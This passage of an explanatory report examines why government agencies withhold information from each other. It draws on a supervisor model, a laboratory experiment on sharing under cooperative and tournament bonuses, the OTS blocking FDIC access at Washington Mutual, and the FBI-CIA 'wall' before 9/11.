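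The home supervisor can learn at most whether the host supervisor wants the bank closed. Banks that the host supervisor wants to keep open score 65 on average, so the home supervisor leaves them open. These include some that score between 30 and 50, which the home supervisor would have closed if it had known their scores. If the home supervisor's limit is 70 instead of 50, even this message is useless, because an average of 65 is too low. The home supervisor then closes every bank, even one that scores 95.

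Holthausen and Rønde show that supervisors cannot achieve the best closure policy unless their countries' interests match perfectly, and that decisions improve as those interests move closer. In a later version, Rønde and Holthausen find that supervisors close some banks that should stay open and spare some that should close. The bank can exploit the disagreement by choosing which country to invest in. A supranational supervisor with no information of its own can sometimes do better, plausibly because it weighs both countries' welfare. Its interests would then be closer to each national supervisor's than theirs are to each other's, giving them less reason to mislead it.

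Evidence from real banks only partly fits the model. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) reports a study by Beck, Silva-Buston and Wagner, who found that banks were more stable where their supervisors cooperated more, but only among smaller cross-border banks. These banks had less risky assets, but not more capital. Sharing information should help most with asset risk, which is hard for a distant supervisor to observe. However, the finding is a correlation, and countries that cooperate may also supervise better in other ways.

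Under the model, two agencies within one government may send each other vague or slanted reports because their missions differ, even if neither wants to beat the other or take its territory. The CIA and the FBI, for example, could disagree over whether to arrest a spy or turn him into a double agent.

### Paying people to share

While the Columbia participants shared a project, an experiment that another team published in 2013 studied information sharing directly. The researchers also discussed its implications for the US Department of Homeland Security. They recruited 100 people to play in pairs and asked each player to reconstruct a database of four entries. Each entry linked two yes-or-no characteristics to whether a case with those characteristics was a "target". In half of the treatments, each player held two of the four entries and the partner held the other two. In the rest, the researchers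 gave each player four random draws from the database, so a player's entries could repeat and usually overlapped with the partner's.

Passing an entry to the partner cost $1. The sender had to re-enter it on the screen and could enter something false. Each player then tried to state the whole database, and only a perfect answer counted. Under the cooperative rule, both players received $12 if either succeeded. Under the tournament rule, the first to succeed received $24 and the other received nothing. Players kept the same partner for the 16 rounds of each treatment and then changed partners. At the end, the researchers paid them for one randomly chosen round.

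A player who cares only about money should share nothing in a single round of the tournament, because each entry costs $1 and can only help the other player win. The participants did share less in tournaments, but nowhere near nothing:

| Bonus rule | Entries each player held | Mean entries shared | Rounds in which neither player shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 2 | 1.616 | 3.4% |
| Tournament | 2 | 1.284 | 9.4% |
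| Cooperative | 4 | 1.721 | 16% |
| Tournament | 4 | 1.140 | 35% |

The tournament rule reduced sharing by about a fifth when players held two entries and by about a third when they held four. Players reconstructed the database correctly about half the time in tournaments and 15 to 20 percentage points more often under the cooperative rule.

Participants seldom sent false entries, but they did it much more often in tournaments. This is odd because sending a false entry cost $1, while sending nothing was free. The researchers suggest that some players may have hoped their partners would count the entries without noticing that one was wrong. An agency might likewise send a rival something worthless to look cooperative.

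#### Returning favours and retaliating

The researchers compared each round with the one before to see how players reacted to each other. Under both rules, people shared more with partners who had just shared with them. When players held two entries each, they shared on average about a quarter of an entry more for each extra entry their partner had shared in the previous round. This figure was nearly the same in tournaments (0.231) as under the cooperative rule (0.258). Players who had just won a tournament round with a correct answer also tended to share more in the next.

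Retaliation depended much more on the rule. After a partner sent something false, players under the cooperative rule shared 0.434 fewer entries in the next round, while players in the tournament barely reacted (0.016 fewer). Players also retaliated by lying. Under the cooperative rule they did so mainly after a partner withheld entries, and in tournaments mainly after a partner lied. In a survey afterwards, players reported more anger at selfish partners under the cooperative rule, where a partner's selfishness could cost them both the bonus.

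The researchers conclude that the cooperative bonus worked mainly by making people readier to punish rather than more generous. The results support this only for players with two entries. With four entries each, the cooperative rule made a larger difference to sharing (0.58 of an entry, compared with 0.33 for players with two), yet the researchers detected no retaliation against lies. They suggest that the effect was hard to measure because people rarely lied, but something else could equally have caused much of the difference.

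#### More information, no more sharing

Doubling the information players held did not make them share more. Under the cooperative rule, the average number of entries shared rose only from 1.616 to 1.721, which could be due to chance, and in tournaments it fell from 1.284 to 1.140. Accuracy fell under the cooperative rule, but the researchers give conflicting accounts of whether it rose slightly or fell in tournaments. They warn that agencies may share less with each other as they collect more data.

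The experiment does not isolate the effect of quantity well enough to support that warning. Players with two entries knew that their partner lacked both, but players with four could easily pay $1 to send an entry the partner already had, which is a good reason to send fewer. The treatments with four entries also always came after those with two, so participants may have been tired or may have learned from earlier partners to be less generous. One result does suggest that abundance itself reduces sharing. Under the cooperative rule, players who happened to hold more distinct entries shared less, perhaps because they thought they could manage alone. An agency with large files of its own might share less for the same reason.

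People who had started with the cooperative rule tended to share more in later cooperative rounds, but less in the tournament with four entries. The researchers take this as a tentative hint that an organisation with a history of rivalry may respond slowly to new incentives.

### From participants to agencies

The two experiments differ in how well people followed the theory. At Columbia, most originators shut out their partner when the model predicted they would, but in the database tournaments, most players kept sharing even when the theory for a single round predicted they would stop. This may be partly because Columbia's participants met a stranger each time, while tournament players faced the same person for 16 rounds and could hope for something in return. The FBI and the CIA have dealt with each other for decades, so in this respect they are more like the tournament players. However,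 the comparison between the experiments is loose because their tasks and payments also differed.

Returning favours and punishing selfishness both require knowing what the other side has done. Players in the laboratory could see how many entries had arrived and knew how many their partner held, but agencies usually lack this information about each other. The CIA, for example, could not retaliate against the Army and the FBI for withholding Venona until it knew that Venona existed. Retaliation therefore probably does less to support sharing between agencies than it did in the laboratory, especially when the information is secret.

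The stakes also differ from those in government. Participants were anonymous individuals who risked a dollar of their own winnings, and no partner's mistake could expose a spy or end a career. They had no earlier dealings that might make them trust or distrust one another. Rivalry alone made them share less, so it can plausibly do the same between agencies, but the size of the effect, a fifth or a third, doesn't show how large it would be in government.

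Participants also decided for themselves. Neither experiment gave anyone the power to overrule them, as an official overruled the manager with the skills list.

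## How a lead regulator kept another out: Washington Mutual, 2004–2008

Washington Mutual, a Seattle savings bank usually called WaMu, collapsed in September 2008 in the largest bank failure in US history. For three years, its main regulator had restricted another federal agency's access to information at the bank. Senate investigators later published the two agencies' letters and internal emails, which give direct evidence of what the officials were thinking. Most of the intelligence cases lack such evidence, and laboratory experiments can't provide it.

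### Two regulators with different jobs

The Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), part of the Treasury, was WaMu's lead regulator. It supervised thrifts, which are banks that specialise in home loans, and was funded by the fees they paid. It examined WaMu, rated its soundness and could order it to change. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insured WaMu's deposits. If WaMu failed, the FDIC would have to repay insured depositors from a fund that banks pay into, so it needed to know how likely a failure was and how much it would cost.

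The OTS and the FDIC could want different things even without any rivalry, like the national supervisors in Holthausen and Rønde's model. William Isaac, a former FDIC chairman, said in August 2008 that the OTS wanted to help WaMu recover, while an insurer wanted to deal with a weak bank before it lost more value.

Until 2005 the FDIC was also the lead regulator of a smaller bank owned by WaMu's parent company. Examiners recalled very good relations during that time, when the OTS routinely borrowed FDIC staff, according to the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Federal Regulatory Oversight of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010). On 1 January 2005 the parent merged the smaller bank into WaMu, and the FDIC lost that role. It kept one examiner permanently assigned to WaMu but needed the OTS's permission to send anyone else.

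Relations soured within the year. One plausible reason is that the FDIC no longer had anything to offer in return, whereas the laboratory players who kept sharing could expect favours back. But other things also changed in 2005, when WaMu moved into riskier lending and the OTS got a new director.

### The 2002 agreement

By law, the FDIC's board could order a special examination of any insured bank when it thought one necessary for insurance purposes. From 1995, FDIC staff could conduct one only with the lead regulator's consent or a vote of the board. The director of the OTS and the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, held two of the board's five seats.

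This arrangement had already failed twice, as the FDIC Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Audit of the FDIC's Use of Special Examination Authority* (2002) recounts. In 1998 the Comptroller's office refused to let the FDIC join an examination of the First National Bank of Keystone, in West Virginia, then relented but limited the number of FDIC examiners. The OTS turned down a similar request about Superior Bank, in Illinois, a few months later. Both banks failed, costing the insurance funds an estimated $1.13 billion. The auditors thought the regulators' reluctance might have kept the banks open longer and increased the losses.

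In January 2002 the regulators agreed on new terms, which the FDIC's chairman, Donald Powell, called "a significant step forward" (FDIC 2002). The FDIC could now examine a bank that posed "heightened risk", meaning one with too little capital or a rating of 3 or worse from its lead regulator. American regulators rate banks from 1 (sound) to 5 (in extreme danger) on a scale called CAMELS, after the initials of the six things they assess: capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. The OTS gave WaMu a 2 every year from 2003 to 2007.

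The FDIC wanted access to find out how risky WaMu was, but first it had to show that WaMu was risky. "Frequently you need access to prove the risk," its chairman, Sheila Bair, told senators in 2010, as The Spokesman-Review reported.

WaMu's business made this worse. From 2005 it shifted from conventional fixed-rate mortgages to subprime loans, which go to borrowers with poor credit, and to loans whose monthly payments might not cover the interest. As long as house prices rose, borrowers in trouble could refinance, so few loans went bad and profits stayed high. In practice, examiners based CAMELS ratings on how a bank was doing at the time. Signs of future losses were in the loan files, where an examiner could see, for instance, that nobody had checked a borrower's income. Without the files, the FDIC would have to wait for losses to lower the rating, when it would be too late to prevent them.

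The agreement also let the FDIC ask to join an examination of a well-rated bank that showed "material deteriorating conditions" or other signs of trouble ahead. The lead regulator judged whether the bank met this test, and the heads of the two agencies settled any dispute. OTS officials decided among themselves that this test, too, required a rating of 3, which made it useless. The FDIC's inspector general, Rymer (2010), pointed out in *The Role of Regulators in Exercising Their Supervision of Washington Mutual Bank* that the agreement contained no such requirement.

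The OTS's rating also limited what the FDIC could charge for insurance. Under the rules at the time, a bank with WaMu's rating and capital paid no premium from 2003 to 2006. The FDIC then charged WaMu about $215 million up to June 2008, but WaMu paid only $51 million of that because Congress had granted credits to banks that had built up the insurance fund in the 1990s.

### From exclusion to failure

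In August 2005 OTS managers told the FDIC for the first time that it should not take an active part in their examinations of WaMu, according to the FDIC's *Examining the Role of Regulators in the Supervision of Washington Mutual Bank* (2010). An internal OTS email of January 2006 read, "Absolutely no FDIC participation on any OTS 1 and 2 rated exams." The FDIC joined an examination that March, but the OTS would not let it read the loan files of Long Beach Mortgage, WaMu's subprime affiliate.

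In September 2006 the OTS refused another FDIC request, saying that the FDIC had not disagreed with any of its findings and so did not need to take part. The FDIC replied that the agreement did not require it to disagree first. The OTS's argument was somewhat circular, since the FDIC would struggle to dispute findings without seeing the evidence behind them. After senior officials in Washington took up the matter, the OTS gave way in November, but insisted that the FDIC send every request for information through the OTS's chief examiner at the bank.

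WaMu moved to a new headquarters that year. For four months, the OTS did not give the FDIC's resident examiner a desk there or access to the electronic library where WaMu stored documents for its regulators. The examiner got both in late October, again after officials in Washington intervened. "I personally think they didn't want us there," George Doerr, an FDIC deputy regional director, told the senators.

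In 2007 the OTS let FDIC examiners into WaMu but withheld the loan files. Federal regulators had recently issued guidance on risky mortgages, which asked banks, for example, to check that borrowers could still afford their payments once a low introductory rate ended. The FDIC wanted to see whether WaMu was following the guidance and offered to split the files with OTS examiners. The OTS replied that an FDIC review would duplicate its own work and burden the bank. In April its regional director revealed that the OTS was giving WaMu more time to comply and had put off its own check of the files, so there was not yet any OTS review of compliance for the FDIC to duplicate. WaMu had calculated that the new standards would cut its lending by a third, and had decided not to adopt them until it had to.

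In 2008 the FDIC asked to send nine examiners. The OTS objected that nine was too many, again refused to let the FDIC see the loan files, and offered its own working papers instead.

By then the two agencies' assessments had drifted apart. The FDIC kept a separate rating of the danger that each large bank posed to its fund, from A (low) to E (serious). Rymer compared it with the OTS's rating over time:

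| Period beginning | OTS rating | FDIC rating |
|---|---|---|
| January 2003 | 2 | B |
| July 2004 | 2 | B/C |
| June 2007 | 2 | C |
| March 2008 | 3 | D |
| June 2008 | 3 | E |

The OTS lowered WaMu's rating to 3 on 27 February 2008, after the bank had lost at least $1 billion in a single quarter. WaMu now met the agreement's definition of heightened risk, seven months before it failed. The FDIC's chronology doesn't mention its examiners getting access to the loan files after the downgrade, so even a poor rating may not have been enough to get them access.

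In May the FDIC calculated that WaMu would need another $5 billion of capital to survive a severe downturn. The OTS rejected the analysis because it did not follow standard accounting rules, and the FDIC replied that a stress test was a different kind of exercise. The agencies argued all summer over whether to lower the rating to 4. On 8 September, when the FDIC tried to have senior officials settle the matter, the OTS's chief operating officer said the regional offices should finish their procedure first. Two days later the FDIC told WaMu's new chief executive that it intended to rate the bank a 4 whatever the OTS did. That day the OTS's director, John Reich, wrote to a deputy about Bair: "I cannot believe the continuing audacity of this woman." American Banker's *Wamu Policing Slammed; Levin Blames OTS Execs* quotes the email, which Reich later said he regretted.

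The OTS accepted the 4 rating on 18 September. Depositors were already withdrawing their money after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, and the OTS closed WaMu a week later. The FDIC immediately sold it to JPMorgan Chase for $1.89 billion, at no cost to the insurance fund. The FDIC estimated that liquidating WaMu instead would have cost about $41 billion. That would have used up about nine-tenths of the fund, which held about $45 billion according to *Senate Subcommittee Holds Second Hearing on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, an announcement by the Senate investigators.

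### Why the OTS kept the FDIC out

*Statement of John M. Reich* (2010) gave four reasons for limiting the FDIC's role at well-rated banks. The law made the lead regulator responsible for the bank. A second agency could leave the bank's staff unsure who was in charge and burden them with duplicate requests. Customers might panic if they learned that the FDIC was on the premises.

These were reasonable concerns. In August 2008 an FDIC official suggested to WaMu's managers, with the OTS in the room, that they find a "strategic partner", and Reich reportedly complained that the regulators should have discussed this among themselves first. Nine more examiners would also have made work for the bank. But none of the four reasons explains why the FDIC's examiner was not given a desk at WaMu. The FDIC had already assigned the examiner, and the bank had already put the documents in the library. No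 law or technical problem stood in the way either. An agency that still refuses once such obstacles are gone is unwilling, and the OTS still refused.

#### Fees

WaMu supplied 12 to 15 percent of the OTS's revenue between 2003 and 2008, according to *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (2010), a collection of evidence from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The Regulatory Review's *Report on Financial Crisis Singles Out the Office of Thrift Supervision* puts this at $30 million or more a year. In 2007 an OTS official described WaMu's chief executive as "my largest constituent assetwise". In spring 2008 an FDIC official wrote that the OTS was well aware of WaMu's "political clout" within the agency.

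A banking company can also influence who regulates it by choosing its legal form. WaMu's merger in 2005 had moved a bank from the supervision of the FDIC and the State of Washington to that of the OTS. A regulator funded by fees might reasonably fear losing them the same way.

Reich put the share at 12 to 13 percent and denied that it made any difference, calling the suggestion an insult to the integrity of bank examiners. Fee dependence would explain leniency towards WaMu better than it explains the exclusion of the FDIC. It might also explain the exclusion, because FDIC examiners were likely to demand tougher treatment of a valuable customer.

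The OTS also kept the FDIC out of an examination of Superior Bank, which had $2.3 billion in assets when it failed, about a quarter of 1 percent of all the assets the OTS supervised. This is evidence that the OTS could refuse the FDIC without a motive like WaMu's fees. Those fees may have strengthened the OTS's resistance, but they cannot have created it.

#### Turf

The emails best support the explanation that the OTS was protecting its turf. In July 2008 an OTS official complained that the FDIC had "confused its role as insurer" with that of the lead regulator. The next month the FDIC was told by email that it had no role until the OTS had ruled on whether WaMu was solvent. The complaint is more about autonomy than credit for the work, since nobody seems to have worried that the FDIC would be praised for a good examination.

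The OTS also guarded its autonomy against other agencies. In March 2008 an OTS official asked for a position paper on why the Treasury, the OTS's parent department, should stay out of WaMu's supervision. In June WaMu's lawyer told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market, that the OTS had instructed the bank not to hand over documents about an OTS review of the bank's property appraisals. The OTS may also have based that instruction on the bank examination privilege, which legally protects regulators' communications with banks.

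Reich's career suggests that the job mattered more than the person. He was vice-chairman of the FDIC before moving to the OTS in August 2005, and in that role he had telephoned the head of the OTS to get a refusal at Superior Bank reversed. He told the Senate that this experience had left him well aware of the FDIC's need for timely information and generally inclined to grant its requests. Yet the OTS began excluding the FDIC from WaMu in the month Reich took over, and continued until the bank failed.

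#### Fear of exposure

An FDIC official whose request the OTS had just turned down wrote in September 2006, "The OTS must really be afraid of what we might come across." The official was guessing, but had some basis for the guess. OTS examiners had criticised WaMu's lending standards year after year. They recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies between 2004 and 2008, but the agency took no formal enforcement action. An FDIC examiner reading the loan files would have found many of the same faults and might well have asked why the OTS had done so little about them.

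The FDIC Office of Inspector General suggested in 2002 that lead regulators kept the FDIC out partly to avoid "second-guessing", which it called a natural tendency. The later evaluation of WaMu likewise found that OTS examiners took the FDIC's requests as an affront to their abilities. This doesn't show that OTS had something to hide, and nobody admits to that in the OTS emails quoted in the Senate's list of exhibits.

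### The FDIC's unused powers

The FDIC had more power than its complaints suggest. The 2002 agreement left in place the law that let its board order a special examination. When every seat was filled, the board's three FDIC directors could outvote the two from other regulators. In 2005 the board also gave the FDIC's chairman authority to resolve disputes under the agreement. The FDIC still kept negotiating with the OTS, and never got the residential loan files it had asked for.

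The FDIC could also have acted against WaMu directly. To do so, it had to recommend action to the OTS in writing, wait up to 60 days, and then ask its own board for approval, though emergencies allowed a quicker route. FDIC officials told the Treasury and FDIC Offices of Inspector General that they had briefly considered this in 2008 but found it easier to try to persuade the OTS. Another senior official, however, told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that the FDIC had never used the power against any bank because the other regulators would have seen it as "an act of war". The FDIC depended on those regulators for information about thousands of banks, and overriding the OTS at WaMu might have made them less cooperative elsewhere.

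Access might not have changed the FDIC's assessment. Its staff knew of the danger, having written a memo in June 2005 on what a housing bubble could do to WaMu, but they agreed with the OTS's rating of 2 until 2008 because the risky loans had not yet produced losses. The examinations they joined did not lead them to challenge the rating before mid-2008. However, those examinations left out the residential loan files, which were the most likely source of a different view.

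Withholding is a weak explanation for the failure, because the OTS could already see the loan files and had the power to act on them. Its chief examiner at WaMu said in 2005 that it was hard to justify more than "constantly nagging" the bank when it was not losing money. The two inspectors general blamed the failure mainly on WaMu's own high-risk lending and faulted the OTS for acting too late. The OTS's secrecy mattered because it kept out the only other agency with both a reason and the power to step in, but that agency had shown little sign of using its power.

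Reich argued that a bank run caused WaMu to fail, and that it would have survived if the run had come two weeks later, after the government raised the limit on insured deposits to $250,000. He may be right about September 2008, but his argument does not address the FDIC's concern that the losses already in WaMu's loans would eventually require far more capital.

The fund lost nothing, but this depended on finding a buyer in the middle of a panic. IndyMac, another thrift supervised by the OTS, had failed in July 2008 after the FDIC ran into some of the same problems monitoring it, and its failure consumed 24 percent of the fund. WaMu's shareholders also fared worse than the fund did in WaMu's failure. Earlier that year, WaMu's management had turned down JPMorgan Chase's offer of about $7 billion for the company.

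### Changing who decides

In April 2010 the two inspectors general recommended that the FDIC renegotiate the agreement. They argued that the FDIC should not have to prove any particular level of risk at a bank large enough to endanger the deposit insurance fund. FDIC staff put a new version to the board that July. *Approval of the Interagency Memorandum of Understanding on Special Examinations* (Thompson, Murton and Glassman, 2010) describes it in detail.

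Under the new terms, the FDIC could examine a large bank with a good rating if its own premium calculation put the bank in the upper two-thirds of the range, so the decision no longer depended only on the lead regulator's rating. The FDIC could also keep up to five full-time staff at the largest and most complex banks without showing that anything was wrong. If a lead regulator refused to let the FDIC join an examination, the FDIC could give notice and carry out its own. The board would let the chairman order such examinations without a vote each time. The FDIC still had to use the lead regulator's reports as far as possible and explain why it needed more.

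These changes gave a lead regulator no new reason to welcome the FDIC, but they made a refusal less effective if the FDIC was willing to go ahead anyway. Going ahead may have become easier, because a step that the other regulators have agreed to in writing looks less hostile.

Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and required the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency to take over its work by July 2011, as HousingWire reported. The Comptroller's office had also kept the FDIC out in the past. It had refused the FDIC's request at Keystone, and auditors found in 2002 that it was still barring FDIC staff from its meetings with the managers of the largest national banks, though the OTS at that time let them attend its own meetings of this kind.

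## Fear of blame and legal liability

At Washington Mutual, the Office of Thrift Supervision was mainly defending its role as lead regulator. Officials may also withhold information to protect themselves, because sharing it could end their careers or land them in court.

### One officer's choice

Suppose an intelligence officer has a file that another agency wants. If he shares it, there is a 20 percent chance that it will lead the other agency to a success, for which he will get some thanks, worth 1 point to him. There is a 1 percent chance that it will leak and expose a spy, and that he will lose his job, which is worth 100 points to him. On average, sharing would leave him 0.8 points worse off (0.2 × 1 − 0.01 × 100). The public would gain 1,000 points from the success and lose 5,000 from the leak, so sharing would leave it 150 points better off on average (0.2 × 1,000 − 0.01 × 5,000),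 but the officer keeps the file because he expects to be worse off himself.

An official who weighs gains and losses equally will still withhold information if he stands to lose more than he can gain by sharing it. Sales argues that intelligence officials are in this position. Government pay mostly follows seniority, so a manager can offer little more than praise for a good decision, but can punish a bad one with a worse posting, a demotion or, rarely, dismissal. It is also obvious whom to blame for a decision to share, whereas managers can hardly punish everyone when a whole group makes the same mistake. Sales knows of no CIA analyst who suffered for joining the mistaken consensus that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

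The officer would share the file if his reward rose above 5 points, if his penalty fell below 20, or if immunity protected him in more than four-fifths of leaks. Smaller changes to the reward and the penalty can also work together:

| Change | Officer's average result from sharing |
|---|---|
| None | −0.8 |
| Reward of 6 instead of 1 | +0.2 |
| Penalty of 15 instead of 100 | +0.05 |
| Immunity in nine leaks out of ten | +0.1 |
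| Reward of 3 and penalty of 50 | +0.1 |

Complete immunity would lead officers to share files they should withhold. Suppose a second file is five times as likely to leak as the first. Sharing it would leave the public 50 points worse off on average, but an officer who faced no penalty would still share it for the chance of thanks. A 5-point penalty for a leak would work better. The officer's gains and losses would then be in the same proportion as the public's, so he would share the first file but not the second.

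Sales suggests that agencies could pay bonuses for sharing, though these would have to be large. They could also judge analysts partly by how often other analysts cite their work, as universities judge scholars. Sales also suggests that Congress could replace criminal penalties for officials with civil penalties for their agencies, and that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions bind the executive branch, could rule in advance that a particular kind of sharing is legal. Such a ruling might protect an official who relied on it even if a court later disagreed.

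Officials who share intelligence with allies face much the same choice, according to *Common Intelligence Cooperation Problems* (Byman, 2025), part of a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Byman finds that all US agencies punish improper sharing heavily and reward good sharing very little. The punishment often falls on the junior official who made the decision, although prosecution is rare. Busy analysts therefore tend to mark documents NOFORN, which bars their release to foreigners. One foreign official said the label had even appeared on information from the official's own service.

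Byman recommends reducing the risk of individual punishment. The report also proposes releasing some documents automatically if nobody decides on a request by a deadline. Doing nothing is now usually the safest choice for an official, but under this proposal it would lead to the release of those documents.

Fear might even explain why an official refused to send out the list of skills for staff attorneys. The official had nothing to gain by sending it, so a slight chance of a complaint would have been reason enough to refuse. But nobody in the story mentions this worry.

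### Laws with unclear limits

An official who shares the wrong information may also risk prosecution. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information unless the law authorises it. An offender faces a fine, up to a year in prison and the loss of his job. Sales points out that it is often unclear who is authorised to see such information. If a chemical company has told the Department of Homeland Security about weaknesses at its plant, a department official may hesitate to tell the local police, even though they would have to respond to an attack there.

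The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the sharing of federal records about individuals. An agency may share them for a "routine use" only if it has announced that use in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. An official who receives an unexpected request may have to judge whether an old announcement covers it.

Vague limits deter people from doing much that the law allows. The officer in the example gains only 0.2 points on average from sharing and could lose 100, so he will share only if the chance of punishment is below 1 in 500. If he expects to be punished for any illegal disclosure, he will refuse to make one that he is 99 percent sure is legal. Sales writes that a rational official will "stop well short" of the "hazy legal limits". The official with the chemical company's report might send the police the plant's evacuation routes but keep back a map of its storage tanks,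 even if sending the map would be legal.

Sales suggests that whether the rules are clear may matter more than what they allow. If Congress banned sharing tank maps and expressly allowed sharing everything else, officials might share more in total than they do now.

Sales uses imagined cases rather than prosecutions to show how these statutes could deter officials, so the examples don't show how often this happens. Agencies also have reasons to support a cautious official. In the 1970s a Senate committee accused the CIA of wiretapping dissidents, opening mail and taking part in assassinations. Sales thinks these accusations hampered the agency for a generation, even without criminal charges.

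### How officials widened the wall

The best-documented case of officials sharing far less than the law allowed is the "wall" between the FBI's intelligence investigators and criminal prosecutors. *Legal Barriers to Information Sharing* (Grewe, 2004), a study for the 9/11 Commission that stayed secret until 2009, traces how the wall developed.

The wall between intelligence investigators and prosecutors began with a reasonable fear of domestic spying. Until the early 1970s, the FBI had illegally wiretapped and watched Americans, including political figures. That history led courts to require that wiretaps under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) be primarily for foreign intelligence. If prosecution became the primary purpose, the special FISA court could end the surveillance, and a criminal court could throw out the evidence. Justice Department lawyers came to treat contact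 between intelligence investigators and prosecutors as a sign that the purpose was prosecution, so each conversation seemed to put a case at risk.

This fear grew in 1994, when the Justice Department prosecuted Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who had spied for Moscow. FBI agents had often consulted prosecutors during the investigation. The department's Office of Intelligence Policy and Review (OIPR), which applied for FISA warrants, worried that a judge might rule that the department had misused the warrants. According to the 9/11 Commission, such a ruling might have allowed Ames to escape conviction. After Ames pleaded guilty, FBI headquarters told agents in such cases not to contact prosecutors without OIPR's permission. Robert Bryant, the FBI's deputy director, warned them that breaking this rule was a "career stopper".

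The department then wrote two sets of rules in 1995. A March memorandum covered only two cases in New York, and its drafters acknowledged that its restrictions went "beyond what is legally required". Sales uses this admission as evidence about the wall in general. But the general procedures that Attorney General Janet Reno issued in July were less strict than their reputation suggests. They required the FBI to tell the department's Criminal Division about signs of a serious federal crime. Prosecutors could advise agents on how to keep a prosecution possible, but could not direct the surveillance. The procedures placed no limits on sharing between FBI agents and did not cover information from the CIA or the NSA.

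Even the July procedures were probably stricter than the law required. The department's lawyers had advised that the statute did not clearly require the primary-purpose test, although courts would probably apply it. Mary Jo White, the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan, objected that no law required the department to stop FBI agents from contacting her office directly.

Officials then applied the procedures much more strictly than they were written. The department had refused OIPR's request to decide what the FBI could tell prosecutors, but OIPR took on this role anyway and threatened to stop presenting the FBI's warrant applications if it could not control the flow of information. Bryant himself wrongly believed that the procedures required OIPR's approval. Agents came to think that they could not share anything from FISA surveillance with colleagues on criminal cases, and later that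 they could not share any intelligence with them.

In 1997 a working group considered asking Reno to restate the procedures. It saw no point in a memorandum that amounted to "And I really mean it this time." Official reviews in 1999, 2000 and 2001 each found that the FBI was still not sharing information as the procedures required. Reno twice rejected a reform in 2000 because OIPR would not agree to it.

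Officials who were careless about keeping intelligence and criminal investigations apart faced penalties. In 2000 the FISA court learned that many warrant applications had contained errors, including wrong accounts of how the FBI was separating the two. The court required agents to get its permission before sharing the results of surveillance related to Osama bin Laden with criminal investigators. It also made everyone who saw this material sign a form acknowledging the limits. One FBI supervisor called the form "a contempt letter", and agents began to fear for their jobs. In March 2001 the court banned an FBI supervisor who had helped prepare faulty applications.

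Agents could therefore expect trouble for sharing too much, while years of sharing too little had led only to critical reports. The officer in the example faced much the same choice. This difference in risk may explain why agents so often misread the rules as stricter than they were.

### The search for al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi

The wall had little to do with the CIA's refusal in January 2000 to tell the FBI about Khalid al-Mihdhar's US visa, because the July procedures did not cover CIA information. CIA officers had found the visa when they searched al-Mihdhar's hotel room in Dubai and copied his passport. A CIA cable then wrongly reported that the FBI already had copies of his travel documents, so some CIA officers may have thought the FBI knew. But this doesn't explain why the agency refused when an FBI agent asked to pass the news on.

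A year later, an FBI agent was investigating al-Qaeda's bombing of the USS Cole, an American warship, in Yemen. He sent the CIA a photograph of a suspect known as Khallad and asked whether al-Qaeda had held a meeting in the region. Al-Qaeda had met in Malaysia, and al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi had been there. The CIA did not answer this request or a second one.

On 11 June 2001 an analyst from FBI headquarters and a CIA analyst met the Cole investigators in New York. The FBI analyst showed them three photographs from the Malaysia meeting, and the investigators asked why they had been taken. She had read NSA reports about the meeting, but their labels barred her from sharing them with criminal investigators without OIPR's permission. She told the investigators she could not say more because of "the wall".

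The CIA analyst knew much more but volunteered nothing. He later said he was not authorised to answer the FBI's questions about CIA information. The FBI analyst assumed that the CIA analyst would have spoken up if he had known the answers. The investigators left without learning that al-Mihdhar had a US visa or that al-Hazmi had flown to the United States.

On 22 August the FBI analyst and a colleague working at the CIA learned that al-Mihdhar had entered the country again on 4 July. Two days later the government had both al-Mihdhar and al-Hazmi on a watchlist. On 28 August the analyst asked the FBI's New York office to find al-Mihdhar. A supervisor there forwarded the request to the Cole investigators, one of whom wanted to join the search.

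The analyst told this agent that the wall barred him from the search because he worked on criminal cases, and that he had to destroy his copy of her request. After consulting the FBI's national security lawyers, she reported that only intelligence agents could join the search or even attend an interview with al-Mihdhar. The agent replied that the wall applied only to information from FISA surveillance, and that "someday somebody will die". She answered that she had not made the rules. She did not tell him that she already had permission to share the NSA's information with criminal agents.

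Grewe concludes that the agent was right. None of the information came from the FBI's own intelligence investigations or from the surveillance that the FISA court had restricted. He could have looked for al-Mihdhar as part of the existing Cole investigation. The hijackings took place two weeks later.

### Fear, misread law, turf or inattention

Turf rivalry still plausibly explains the CIA's refusal in January 2000, since the agency described the matter as none of the FBI's business. It explains less well why the two men were not put on the watchlist earlier, because the State Department, which kept the list, was not competing to run the investigation.

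The CIA analyst may have stayed silent in June to protect turf, because he feared exceeding his authority, or for both reasons. He could have asked his superiors for permission after the meeting but did not. The FBI analyst read the labels on the NSA's reports correctly, but she didn't ask OIPR for permission either.

The NSA had added those labels out of excessive caution and for convenience. During the alarm over possible attacks at the end of 1999, Reno had required them for reports on the surveillance of three people abroad. The NSA found it too difficult to identify those reports, so it labeled everything related to bin Laden. None of the reports on al-Mihdhar's travel had needed the labels.

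The strongest example of misread law is the agent's exclusion from the search in August. The analyst had asked the NSA for permission to share, which someone trying to hoard information would hardly have done. The Hoover Institution's *Skating on Stilts*, by Stewart Baker, blames fear instead. In this account, agents who wanted to look for the terrorist stopped because they feared ending up like the supervisor the court had censured. Both explanations can be true, because the FBI's fear of the court had helped create the strict rules that the analyst thought she had to follow, whether or not she was afraid herself.

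The case of Zacarias Moussaoui, the flight student whom agents in Minneapolis detained that August, helps distinguish fear from inattention. The agents wanted to search his laptop and open a criminal investigation. No law or procedure prevented the investigation, but FBI headquarters forbade it out of caution, thinking the FISA court might then refuse a warrant. Headquarters later decided that it lacked the evidence for a FISA warrant, so it no longer had any reason to avoid seeking a criminal one. The officials involved all said that going back to ask for a criminal warrant hadn't occurred to them.

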